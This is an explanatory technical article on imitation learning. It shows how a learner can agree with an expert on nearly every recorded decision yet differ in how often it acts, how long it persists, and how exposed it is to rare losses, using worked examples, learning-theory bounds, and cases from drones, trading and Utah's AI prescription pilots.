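# When imitation learners match an expert's decisions but not its overall behavior or risk

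## How can a learner match an expert's decisions and still behave differently?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system, called the learner, learns to act from records of skilled behavior. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call the source of those records the expert. The expert may be a person driving a car, or a computer program that performs well but runs too slowly for daily use. The approach goes back to the late 1980s and early self-driving systems such as ALVINN, which turned camera images directly into steering commands. Researchers have since applied it to robotics, video games, medical treatment and text generation. It is appealing because recording skilled behavior, such as good driving, is easier than writing down what it consists of.

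A learner can make the same choice as its expert in nearly every recorded situation and still behave differently when it acts on its own. It may act more or less often than the expert, continue a course of action for longer, or fail catastrophically more often.

A state is the situation a decision-maker faces when choosing an action. For a car, it might be the camera image and current speed; for a trader, today's prices and holdings. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, that action has probability 1. A run is one complete sequence of decisions and their consequences, and the horizon, written T, is the number of decisions in it. For example, Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a network to set throttle, brake and steering twenty times a second in a driving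 simulator, so a one-minute run has a horizon of 1,200 decisions.

The simplest way to train a learner is behavior cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes collecting the expert's states and actions, picking a model flexible enough to capture the expert's behavior, and choosing a loss, a number that grows as the model's predicted actions depart from the expert's. Training then adjusts the model to make the loss over the recordings as small as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same technique that teaches a program to label photographs. But unlike a wrong label, which doesn't affect which photograph comes next, a wrong turn of the wheel changes what the car's camera sees from then on.

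### Testing on the expert's situations and on the learner's own

An evaluator can test a learner in two ways. The first is to hold back some of the expert's recordings from training, show the learner each recorded state, and count how often its choice agrees with the expert's. This measures the decision match, but the learner's choices have no effect on later states, because every state comes from the recording. The second is to let the learner act, so that each choice helps determine the next state, and measure what happens over the whole run.

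Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced notation for this distinction that much of the field still uses. Each policy π, run for T steps, produces its own distribution of states, d(π), which describes how often it visits each state. Behavior cloning minimizes the average loss over d(expert). But when the learner is in use, the loss that matters is the average over d(learner), which nobody can compute in advance because it depends on the policy still being trained. After one mistake, the learner may reach states the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow, so errors can multiply as T grows.

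A learner can closely match an expert's decisions on recorded flights and still fail when it flies on its own. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) used behavior cloning to train a network to fly a simulated quadrotor through forests. The training data were about 5.5 million frames from the expert, a planning program with privileged information about the simulated world. On 5,000 expert frames held out of training, the network picked the same type of maneuver as the expert 98.0% of the time, and its commanded velocity differed from the expert's by a median of 0.02 meters per second. When the network controlled the quadrotor itself, it completed none of 60 missions, crashing in about half and running out of time in the rest.

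To find the cause, Lee swapped one input at a time for the same input from another frame. Swapping the camera image changed the network's command by a median of 0.01 meters per second, while swapping the record of its previous command changed it by 0.85. The network had learned to repeat its previous command. This works almost perfectly on recordings of a smooth flyer, whose next command is almost always close to the last one, but it is useless in the air, where nothing corrects the drift. Lee also had the expert label states that another learned policy had reached in training flights. The cloned network and the expert were unchanged, but on these new states they agreed on only 56.8% of frames.

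A small error on the expert's states is compatible with success as well as complete failure. Kieto's driving network had an average steering error of about 0.013, on a scale from −1 to 1, in recorded situations, and it drove for hours without a collision, alone on the road. Kieto classes those drives as observed rather than measured, so they are weaker evidence than Lee's counted missions. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive, but that a better choice of recordings and error measure makes prediction error a better guide to driving performance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described it as unclear whether the usual comparisons with human drivers reflect performance on the road.

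### Frequency, persistence and tail exposure

A learner that completes its runs can still differ from its expert in ways that are harder to notice than a crash. Three quantities capture most of these differences.

Frequency is how often the learner takes an action, or the share of time for which it holds a position. Over a run of T decisions:

frequency of an action = (number of decisions on which the learner takes it) / T

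Persistence is how long a course of action lasts once it has begun. Call an unbroken stretch of days in a position a spell. Then:

mean spell = (days in the position) / (number of spells)

Two traders who each hold a stock on twenty trading days in a year hold it equally often, even if one holds it for four consecutive weeks and the other on twenty separate days.

Tail exposure covers how likely the worst outcomes are and how bad they are. Their probability is P(L > z), where L is the loss over a run and z is the chosen threshold for an extreme loss. The standard measure of their size in finance is expected shortfall, the average outcome in, say, the worst 5% of cases. L can also stand for anything else that gets worse as it grows, such as the length of a spell, with z set to twenty days.

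When an expert mostly does nothing, a learner can match most of its decisions and still be far off in how often it acts. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy*, asked general-purpose language models to predict, one day ahead, whether each of 80 people trading with virtual money would trade. The people did not trade on 75.22% of the days, so a rule that always predicts "no trade" would be right equally often. The most accurate model, GPT-5.6-Sol, was right on 79.18% of days but predicted only 34.85% of the days on which people traded. These figures imply that the model predicted trading on about 13% of days, roughly half the true rate of 24.8%.

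A model can also match how often investors trade and still get the days wrong. In the same study, GPT-5.6-Luna predicted trading on 26.6% of days, close to the actual rate, but missed about four in ten of the days when trades actually took place. All these predictions started from the investor's real record up to the previous evening, so they tested the models on the expert's situations. He and colleagues also let the predicted trades accumulate in simulated portfolios, and the results differed widely between two investors whose activity the simulation had matched about equally well. The simulated return was 1.8 percentage points away from the real one for the first investor and 19.4 points away for the second, who gained 11.0% while the simulation lost 8.4%. The researchers fitted the trade sizes after the fact and present the pair as an illustration, so it shows that such a divergence can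 occur but not how common it is.

### An example: in or out of a position

For example, suppose that each day an expert is either in a risky position or out of it. The expert enters with probability 0.02 on each day out and leaves with probability 0.18 on each day in. The learner enters with the same probability as the expert but leaves with probability 0.09.

| | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
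| Chance of entering, on a day out | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of leaving, on a day in | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Share of days in the position | 10% | 18.2% |
| Entries per 250 days | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Mean spell | 5.6 days | 11.1 days |
| Chance that a spell exceeds 20 days | 1.9% | 15.2% |

Start with the share of days in the position. Write p for the chance of entering, q for the chance of leaving and f for the share of days in. Over a long run there must be as many exits as entries, give or take one. Entries happen at the rate p(1 − f) per day and exits at the rate qf. Setting the two equal gives

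f = p / (p + q)

which is 0.02/0.20 = 10% for the expert and 0.02/0.11 = 18.2% for the learner.

In the situations the expert encounters, nine days in ten are days out, and on those days the two rules are identical. On the other tenth of days, their chances of leaving differ by 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. The rules therefore differ on 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9% of decisions and agree on 99.1%.

Both rules involve chance, and that figure assumes the expert and learner act on the same random draw each day, a number between 0 and 1. The expert leaves if the number is below 0.18 and the learner if it is below 0.09, so they disagree only when it falls in between. If they draw separately, chance raises their disagreement to 5.9% of days. A perfect copy of the expert, also drawing separately, would disagree with the expert on 6.5% of days. A plain count of agreements would therefore rank the flawed learner above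 a perfect copy, because the learner more often takes the more likely action, which on a day in is to stay.

If the holder leaves with probability q each day, a spell lasts more than n days with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, because the holder has to stay n times in a row. Adding these probabilities over n = 0, 1, 2 and onward gives the mean length, 1/q, which is 5.6 days for the expert (q = 0.18) and 11.1 days for the learner (q = 0.09). The chance that a spell exceeds 20 days is 0.82²⁰ = 1.9% for the expert and 0.91²⁰ = 15.2% for the learner. Halving the chance of leaving therefore doubles the average spell and makes a spell of more than 20 days eight times as likely. This ratio grows with the threshold and is about 64 for spells of more than 40 days.

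Over a trading year of 250 days, the learner enters the position slightly less often than the expert, 4.1 times against 4.5, because it spends fewer days out of the position and so has fewer chances to enter. A supervisor who watched only the number of trades would think the learner slightly more cautious than the expert. But the learner holds the position for more than 20 days at a stretch about once every nineteen months, while the expert does so about once every twelve years. If a market crash is equally likely on any day, the learner is 1.8 times as likely as the expert to be in the position when it happens.

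The expert's records cover both of the example's two states, whereas Lee's drone failed in states that its expert seldom or never visited. The learner has one slightly wrong probability, which it applies again on every day it remains in the position. For the same reason, comparing the rules decision by decision on the learner's own runs would help very little. The learner is in the position on 18.2% of days, so the two rules differ there on 0.182 × 0.09 = 1.6% of decisions, which is nearly double the original figure but still small enough to overlook. Detecting the difference in behavior requires measuring the share of days spent in the position and the length of each spell.

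One also has to measure them for long enough. Suppose the learner takes over with the expert's 10% chance of being in the position. The gap between this chance and the learner's long-run share is multiplied by 1 − 0.02 − 0.09 = 0.89 each day. The chance that the learner is in the position is therefore 13.6% after five days and 17.4% after twenty. A one-week trial would show less than half of the change.

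### Approval by agreement

These distinctions matter wherever a system is allowed to act because it agrees with experts. Utah has made such agreement a condition of a medical trial. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has agreed to relax licensing enforcement for twelve months so that an AI system from Legion Health, a virtual clinic, can renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy and must agree with the system more than 98% of the time. For the next 1,000, the review comes afterwards and the required agreement rises to 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly. The state stresses that the arrangement is not an endorsement of the technology, and on December 2, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) still described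 the pilot as planned for this year. Utah has meanwhile widened the program. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

The argument depends only on the test, so it applies whether or not Legion trained its system by imitation. The example learner's 99.1% agreement rate is above both of Utah's thresholds. Because a patient's renewals come in sequence, a system slightly slower than a physician to send patients back for reassessment could pass a request-by-request review and still leave some patients on an unsuitable drug for much longer. There is no evidence that Legion's system does this, and Legion's agreement with Utah includes other protections. The system must hand a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania or severe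 side effects, and Legion must report every month how many renewals the system accepted and denied, along with any harm to patients. Those reports cover how often the system approves renewals and some of the worst outcomes. A count of each patient's consecutive renewals would also show how long patients go without being sent back.

A system can disagree with experts without causing harm. In the first five months of an earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic also graded disagreements by medical risk, which distinguishes how often the AI differed from physicians and how serious the differences were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page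 from about three months into the pilot, puts none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is modest evidence of safety, because the company did the grading itself and a practitioner still had to authorize every request at that stage.

Sometimes a learner is meant to behave differently from the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that some tasks require the expert's exact path while others allow a different route to a similar result, and that several recent methods aim to correct an expert's flaws instead of copying them. In the in-or-out example, the learner's longer spells may be an improvement if the expert tends to sell good positions too early out of nerves. They are a danger if losses mount the longer a position stays open, and they don't matter if the position is tiny. We can't tell from the arithmetic which case applies. But a firm that set its reserves for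 a position held one day in ten now has one held nearly two days in ten, and it would need to know that even if the learner were making it money.

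## What does imitation-learning theory guarantee about a whole run?

Behavior cloning keeps the learner's average error small in the situations the expert encounters. In the oldest general result on what this guarantees over a whole run, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of T, the number of decisions in the run. Work from 2024 onward found that one training loss can remove this growth, but only under conditions that real learners often fail to meet.

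### The quadratic bound

Suppose each decision carries a cost between 0 and 1, and write J for a policy's expected total cost over T decisions. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the expert's states, that the learner picks a different action from the expert. The 2010 theorem, as Ross and colleagues restate it, is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The T²ε bound holds for any environment and any way of assigning each decision a penalty between 0 and 1. If the learner and the expert start in the same state and face the same random outcomes, the learner stays in the expert's states as long as it chooses as the expert would. Its error rate in those states averages ε, so the chance that it departs from the expert at least once in T decisions is at most Tε. After a departure, the recordings give no information about what the learner will do. In the worst case, it receives a penalty of 1 on every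 remaining decision, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound.

No better bound holds in general. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the learner's cost is (1 − εT) J(expert) + T²ε. This is the expected cost if the learner goes wrong at once with probability εT, incurring a cost of T, and otherwise does as well as the expert. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it receives the correct previous item and errs with probability ε. In use it receives its own previous output, so an error carries forward until another error happens to reverse it. With ε = 0.009 and T = 250, their formula gives about 98 expected mistakes, compared with 2.25 if errors did not carry forward.

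In the in-or-out example, the learner disagrees with the expert on 0.9% of decisions over a 250-day year, so T²ε = 562.5. The total cost of 250 decisions cannot exceed 250, so the bound rules out nothing. It is informative only when ε is below 1/T, which here means agreement above 99.6%. For the bound to guarantee that the extra cost stays under 5% of the maximum, agreement would have to reach 99.98%.

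The bound is this weak because it allows for a learner that never recovers from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove another that takes recovery into account. Let ε′ be the error rate in the learner's own states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′

In the in-or-out example, suppose each day in the position has a cost of 1. If the learner wrongly stays in and the expert then takes over, the effect of that decision is multiplied by 1 − 0.02 − 0.18 = 0.8 each day, so it adds 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 expected days in the position. The learner disagrees with the expert on 1.64% of decisions in its own runs, which gives 5 × 250 × 0.0164, or about 20 extra days a year. The long-run shares give the same result, since the learner is in the position on 18.2% of 250 days and the expert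 on 10%. This bound is therefore exact in the example, although the quadratic bound is useless there.

Measuring ε′ requires running the learner and asking what the expert would have done in the states the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, a training method based on this idea.

### Log loss fits whole runs

Both bounds start from a count of wrong decisions. In practice, training often minimizes log loss instead, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the choice of loss matters greatly over long runs. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate this result and investigate where it fails to hold.

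The argument begins with the probability of a complete run under a policy π:

P(run) = P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

Here s₁ is the first state and a₁ the first action. The factors written with P describe the environment and don't depend on the policy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log loss added up over a run equals minus the logarithm of the run's probability, apart from a term that the policy cannot affect. Minimizing log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. Training fits a distribution over entire runs even though it processes one decision at a time.

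Maximum likelihood comes with a standard guarantee about a particular distance between distributions, the Hellinger distance D. For two distributions P and Q over runs,

D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²

where the sum covers every possible run. D² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when no run is possible under both. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner can represent, |Π| the number of them, and n the number of recorded expert runs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

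D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the run, T, does not appear in the bound. A longer run gives the learner more chances to go wrong, but each recorded run also contains more decisions to learn from, and the two effects cancel.

The theorem assumes that the expert's policy is in Π, that the n runs are independent draws from the environment in which the learner will act, and that training finds the maximum-likelihood policy. Π can be infinite if a measure of its size replaces |Π|. Independent runs are hard to get in finance, because ten years of one trader's record is ten runs at best, and neighboring years share market conditions.

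The guarantee can also depend on the horizon T through |Π|. If the learner has a separate rule for every step, the number of possible policies multiplies with each step, so log |Π| grows in proportion to T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that with |S| states the loss of reward can be as large as about |S|T²/n, even if the learner can query the expert as it acts. This is consistent with the guarantee, because one factor of T comes from the expert's rule, which can differ at every step, and the other comes from total reward, which can reach T. The guarantee is therefore independent of the horizon when the learner applies the same rule at every step and total reward is on a fixed scale.

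If every run is scored from 0 to R, by any rule, the average scores of the learner and an expert whose choices involve chance differ by at most R × D, so the guaranteed gap shrinks like 1/√n. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, Foster and colleagues obtained the faster rate 1/n. To see why, let m be the product of the probabilities the learner gave to the expert's actions along one of the expert's runs. The chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run is the average of 1 − m over the expert's runs, and D² is the average of 2(1 − √m). Since 1 − m is never more than 2(1 − √m), the chance of even one departure is at most D². The average lost reward is therefore at most R × D², which shrinks like 1/n.

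If the learner in the in-or-out example chooses each of its two probabilities from 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99, there are 9,801 possible policies, and with δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 12.2. A thousand recorded years would then guarantee D² ≤ 0.024. The learner's average share of days in the position would be within 16 percentage points of the expert's, or within 2.4 points if the expert were deterministic and D² were the same. The typical error would be much smaller than these bounds.

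### Rare events converge last

A bound on D applies to everything that happens in a run, including how often the learner acts, whether any spell exceeds twenty days, and whether the loss passes a threshold. It is a stronger guarantee than agreement between the distributions of total return. If the conditions hold, all these statistics approach the expert's as n grows, but those for rare events do so most slowly. The derivation and figures that follow are this report's own.

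Let A be any set of runs, such as those with an extreme loss. List the square roots of the probabilities of the runs in A, once under the expert and once under the learner, and treat each list as the coordinates of an arrow. The expert's arrow has length √P(A), because the squares of its coordinates add up to P(A), and the learner's has length √Q(A). The lengths of two arrows cannot differ by more than the distance between their tips, and that distance is at most D. Hence

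|√P(A) − √Q(A)| ≤ D

and the learner's probability of the event is at most (√P(A) + D)².

| Expert's probability of the event | Learner's maximum, D² = 0.01 | Learner's maximum, D² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.3% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.21% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 0.01% | 1.2% | 0.04% |

With D² = 0.01, an event that happens in one in ten of the expert's runs can be at most 1.7 times as likely for the learner, and one that happens in one in a thousand can be up to 17 times as likely. The inequality also allows the learner's probability of the rarer event to fall to zero, which is a problem if the event is protective, such as an emergency stop.

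Keeping an event of probability p within four times its original probability requires √Q(A) ≤ 2√p, and D² ≤ p is enough for that. By the theorem, this takes

n = 2 log(|Π|/δ) / p

expert runs. For p = 0.001 and the 9,801 policies above, that is about 24,000 runs, in which the expert would meet the event about 24 times.

In general, even a cleverer method can't make do with far fewer recorded runs. There is a 37% chance that the event never occurs in 1/p runs, and two experts who behave differently only when it occurs would then leave identical records. But fewer runs can be enough if the event is rare only because it takes many ordinary decisions in a row. In the in-or-out example, a spell of more than twenty days is an ordinary decision to stay, repeated twenty times. A learner that estimates the daily chance of leaving to within 0.01 of the expert's 0.18 would put the chance of such a spell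 between 1.5% and 2.4%, compared with a true 1.9%, and it could learn the daily chance from short spells alone. This may not work for a market crash, because an expert's behavior in calm markets may give no clue to its behavior in a crash.

Expected shortfall is even harder to bound, because it depends on the size of the losses as well as their probability. With D² = 0.01, the largest possible loss could occur in about 1% of the learner's runs, or a fifth of the worst 5%, even if the expert never suffers it. If that loss is ten times the expert's average over its own worst 5%, those runs would nearly triple the expected shortfall. If losses have no upper limit, no D above zero limits their average, however small D is.

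### Small differences per decision add up

Another way to compare policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount, in nats, by which the learner's log loss exceeds that of the expert's own policy, which is the lowest achievable. It suits whole runs because it adds up across decisions. By the chain rule, the divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over runs is the sum, over the T decisions, of the average divergence between their policies in the expert's states. The calculation below for the in-or-out example is again this reference's own.

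On days out the divergence is zero. On days in, where the chances of leaving are 0.18 and 0.09, it is

0.18 log(0.18/0.09) + 0.82 log(0.82/0.91) = 0.039 nats

The expert is in the position on a tenth of days, so the average over all decisions is 0.0039 nats. Over a year of 250 decisions the total is 0.98, or about 1 nat, so a typical year of the expert's record is about e = 2.7 times as probable under the expert's rule as under the learner's. The corresponding D² is about 0.5, a quarter of its maximum.

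Someone monitoring the training would see almost none of this. The expert's choices involve chance, so even a perfect copy has an average log loss of 0.135 per decision, compared with 0.139 for the flawed learner. An observer who doesn't know the perfect copy's loss can't tell that 0.139 is too high.

Mistaking 0.18 for 0.09 would be unsurprising with one year of recordings but very unlikely with a hundred. In one year the expert spends only 25 days in the position and leaves it four or five times. If the learner estimates both daily probabilities from n recorded years of T days each, the squared error of each estimate shrinks like 1/(nT). The divergence over a run is T times a multiple of that squared error, so the T's cancel and the total is about 1/n nats. With one year of recordings, the average divergence would therefore be roughly 1 nat.

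Wang and Yang (2026) point out in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* that a policy's log loss on fresh data can fall while its imitation gets worse. Log loss is the sum of the policy's divergence from the expert and the expert's own unpredictability, so it ranks policies correctly only when all of them face the same situations. In the paper's small constructed example, a fixed policy moves to a different mix of situations. Its divergence from the expert rises by 0.042 nats, but its log loss falls by 0.065 nats because the expert is more predictable in the new mix.

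### When the learner cannot represent the expert

The guarantee for log loss assumed that some policy in Π equals the expert's. According to *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), most theory makes this assumption, but it often fails in practice. Misspecification, where no policy in Π equals the expert's, has several ordinary causes. A small network may be unable to reproduce a large one. The expert may also use past observations that the learner doesn't retain, or information that the learner cannot observe, as the planner that trained Lee's drone did.

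Rohatgi and colleagues show that training with log loss can then select a bad policy, however many runs are used. In their construction, the learner has two policies to choose from, and neither equals the expert. With the numbers set for a run of 250 decisions, Policy A is perfect except in one run in a thousand, where it makes every decision at random. Policy B's only possible mistake is on the first decision, which it has a one-in-five chance of getting wrong in 17.3% of runs.

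| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 0.05% | 0.014% |
| Average log loss per run, in nats | 0.173 | 0.039 |
| Share of runs with at least one wrong decision | 0.1% | 3.5% |

B has a much lower log loss than A and agrees with the expert more often, but it goes wrong in 35 times as many runs. Log loss penalizes A for all 250 decisions in its bad runs, although each run can only be ruined once. A is much better if a wrong opening decision can ruin the run, but B is better if it does no lasting harm. The recordings can't show which is true because they contain no rewards.

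Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the expert and the policy chosen by log loss can exceed that of the best available policy by a factor proportional to T log W. Here T is the horizon, and the expert's probability for an action is never more than W times the probability any available policy gives it. They also prove a matching upper bound, though it is looser when high confidence is required. Without such a W, log loss can fail completely even when a good policy is available.

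These results cover language models, which produce text by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Training a model to predict the next token with log loss is behavior cloning, with the writer of the text as the expert and the text so far as the state. Rohatgi and colleagues cite their theorem as support for the view that misspecification causes the decline in quality seen in long generated texts. The theorem shows that misspecification could cause this decline, but whether it does in a particular model has to be tested empirically.

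Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method built from separate losses for each step, whichever losses it uses, must sometimes incur a factor proportional to T. The theorem assumes a learner with a separate rule for each step, and its example uses an extremely small degree of misspecification, 2 to the power −T, so it does not establish whether the factor is unavoidable at realistic levels. The recordings contain enough information to avoid the growth, since an estimator from the statistics literature achieves a constant factor. It compares the probabilities of whole runs under rival policies and caps the influence of any single run, but it requires a search that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, for one simple family of text-generating models, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor, assuming a standard conjecture from cryptography.

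Wang and Yang split the smallest achievable divergence into two parts: information about the expert's action that the learner never receives, and the learner's inability to make full use of what it does receive. A larger network reduces only the second part. In their example with four situations, a learner that cannot distinguish the two situations in each of two pairs loses 0.051 nats per decision, whatever its size. If the same loss recurred on each of 250 decisions, the total would be nearly 13 nats by the chain rule. They calculated these examples from invented distributions and did not train a robot.

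*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where an expert sees a hidden state that the learner must infer from observations. Suppose the learner weighs its evidence correctly and acts as the expert would in a state drawn from its beliefs. Then the distance between the learner's run distribution and the expert's is at most twice the sum, over all decisions in the run, of the probability that the learner's best guess of the hidden state is wrong given everything it has observed. A distance of 1, the maximum, means the distributions are completely different. If the best guess is right 99.9% of the time, the limit over 250 decisions is 0.5. At 99%, the limit is 5, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

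The researchers then trained simulated walking robots and found that the hidden state remained partly unpredictable, although they could not rule out imperfect training as the reason. Imitating the expert that sees the full state also did worse relative to ordinary trial-and-error learning as they added noise to the robots' motors. This fits their theoretical finding that randomness in the environment can leave an error that imitation cannot remove.

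### When actions are continuous

The bounds so far can fail when an action, such as turning a steering wheel, can take any value in a range. If the expert steers by 0.1300 and the learner by 0.1301, the difference counts as an error. The learner is therefore counted as wrong on practically every decision, and its Hellinger distance from a deterministic expert is at its maximum. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner can estimate a simple continuous rule ever more precisely while its error rate stays at 100%. The earlier guarantee can still apply when the expert's steering varies at random, because the learner then has a probability density to match.

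Even when error is measured by its size, a small average error in the expert's situations can become large over a run. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which a learner can achieve a small training error, but its error in use over T steps grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T until it reaches a ceiling. The constants are unspecified, so the result gives a growth rate but can't be used to predict the error of any one system. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at T = 100 and about 200,000 at T = 250.

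The tasks look safe because the expert is deterministic, its actions change smoothly with the state, and the system is stable. Stability here means that the effect of a small push dies away, whether or not the expert is in control. The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Two systems, each with its own expert, can produce almost the same recordings even though a correction that steadies one would destabilize the other. The learner could avoid this risk by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. Any smooth policy that does imitate the expert will destabilize one of the two systems, where small deviations will compound.

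The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, even one that knows the reward. It covers only policies that react smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. The researchers also prove that if the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth, whatever kind of policy it produces.

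In stable systems, there are ways to limit compounding error. A learner that knows how the system responds can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, and its error in use is then at most a fixed multiple of its training error, however long the run. Plain behavior cloning also suffices if the expert stabilizes the system and its recordings are spread widely enough around its usual path. More complex policies can also help. In simulations of the researchers' hardest stable system, ordinary cloning drifted badly, while a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better. Committing to four or eight actions at a time before observing the system again improved it further. Doing nothing had a larger error at first but ended with a smaller error than any of the learned policies.

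A trader's choice between holding and selling is discrete, so the log-loss guarantee can apply to it, but how much to hold is close to continuous. Rounding the amounts to a fixed set of sizes would make that choice discrete too, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can compound exponentially. Whether it does depends on how the system responds, so the risk is lower for a small investor whose trades don't move the price than for a fund whose trades do.

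## Why does a learner act more or less often than its expert?

Training gives a learner a probability for each action in each state, but the user must choose how to turn those probabilities into decisions. One rule is to take the most likely action every time. The other is to sample an action at random according to the learned probabilities, so an action with probability 0.18 comes up 18% of the time. The same learner can act at very different rates under the two rules.

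Suppose a learner has recovered the expert's probabilities exactly in the in-or-out example, 0.02 for entering and 0.18 for leaving. On a day out the most likely action is to stay out, and on a day in it is to stay in. A learner that always takes the most likely action therefore agrees with the expert on

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 96.4%

of decisions, and if it starts outside the position it never enters.

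If the learner starts inside, it never leaves. If it has the expert's 10% chance of starting inside, then over many runs it holds the position on exactly 10% of days, as the expert does, and a supervisor who pooled the runs would see the right frequency. But in each single run, the learner holds the position either always or never.

If a learner samples its actions, the frequency of an action is its average probability over the states the learner visits. A learner that always picks the most likely action takes an action only in the states where it is more probable than every alternative, which can make the action more or less frequent. For example, if an expert trades with probability 0.6 every day, this learner will trade every day. If the expert trades with probability 0.45 on half of all days and 0.05 on the rest, it trades on one day in four overall, but the learner never trades.

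### Accuracy rewards inaction

Suppose an expert takes a rare action with probability p. A learner that never takes it agrees with the expert with probability 1 − p. A learner that takes it with probability p, independently of the expert, agrees with probability p² + (1 − p)². The first probability is larger by p(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half, so choosing the learner that agrees more often means choosing the one that never takes the action.

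Between the two rules lies a continuous range, set by the sampling temperature τ. Each probability is raised to the power 1/τ, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

new π(a) = π(a)^(1/τ) / Σ π(b)^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Lower temperatures sharpen them, moving probability toward the action that already has most of it, and as τ approaches 0 the learner always takes the most likely action. Temperatures above 1 flatten them. For a learner that starts outside the position and knows the expert's probabilities exactly, the long-run effects are:

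| Temperature | Agreement in the expert's situations | Share of days in the position | Entries per 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.6% | 28.2% | 22.5 |
| 1 | 93.5% | 10% | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 94.9% | 5.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 96.1% | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| Near 0 | 96.4% | 0% | 0 |

Only the second row reproduces the expert, although three of the other four rows show higher agreement. At a temperature of 0.5, the learner enters about once in ten years.

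### Eighty simulated investors

In the investor study by He and colleagues, some learners act too rarely and others too often. The researchers recorded more than 230,000 interactions between 80 volunteers and a trading platform over three months. At each market close, a language model received a profile of one investor's past behavior, their activity over the last seven trading days, their current portfolio and the state of the market. It then predicted whether the investor would trade the next day, whether they would buy or sell, and which assets they would trade. Investors traded on 307 (24.8%) of the 1,239 participant-days scored.

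| Predictor | Share of days with a predicted trade | Accuracy | Share of real trading days found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no trade" | 0% | 75.22% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 13.3% | 79.18% | 34.85% |
| Same as the day before | 21.1% | 79.82% | 51.79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 26.6% | 78.05% | 59.28% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 44.6% | 68.60% | 76.55% |

The first-column values for Sol, Gemini and the "same as the day before" rule were calculated from the study's accuracy, precision and recall figures. Sol predicted too few trades, while Gemini-3-Flash predicted them nearly twice as often as people made them. Luna's rate was close to the true one because it missed 125 days when the investor traded but predicted trades on 147 days when the investor did nothing, so its errors almost canceled.

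The "same as the day before" rule is the study's persistence baseline, which predicts a trade if the investor traded the day before and no trade otherwise. It was more accurate than any of the language models, and the researchers found no reliable improvement over it. The rule works because trading days cluster. The table implies that investors traded on about 61% of days that followed a trading day and about 15% of days that followed an idle one. The baseline is therefore a case of most-likely play, since it picks the more likely outcome given only the previous day.

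It also needs to be told each day what the real investor did the day before. If it ran on its own predictions, it would repeat its first day forever, much as Lee's drone repeated its last command. Sampling with the same two probabilities, 61% and 15%, would instead give trades on about 28% of days in the long run, not far from the real rate. Sol seems to have relied on the same signal. Withholding the record of recent trades lowered its accuracy by 23.5 percentage points, while withholding any other single source of information lowered it by at most 1.4.

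The seven language models in the study did worse on rarer kinds of trading day. The investors sold without buying on 71 days, and each model identified between three and six of them. The investors both bought and sold on 127 days, so always predicting "both" would be correct on 41.37% of trading days, compared with 42.02% for the best model.

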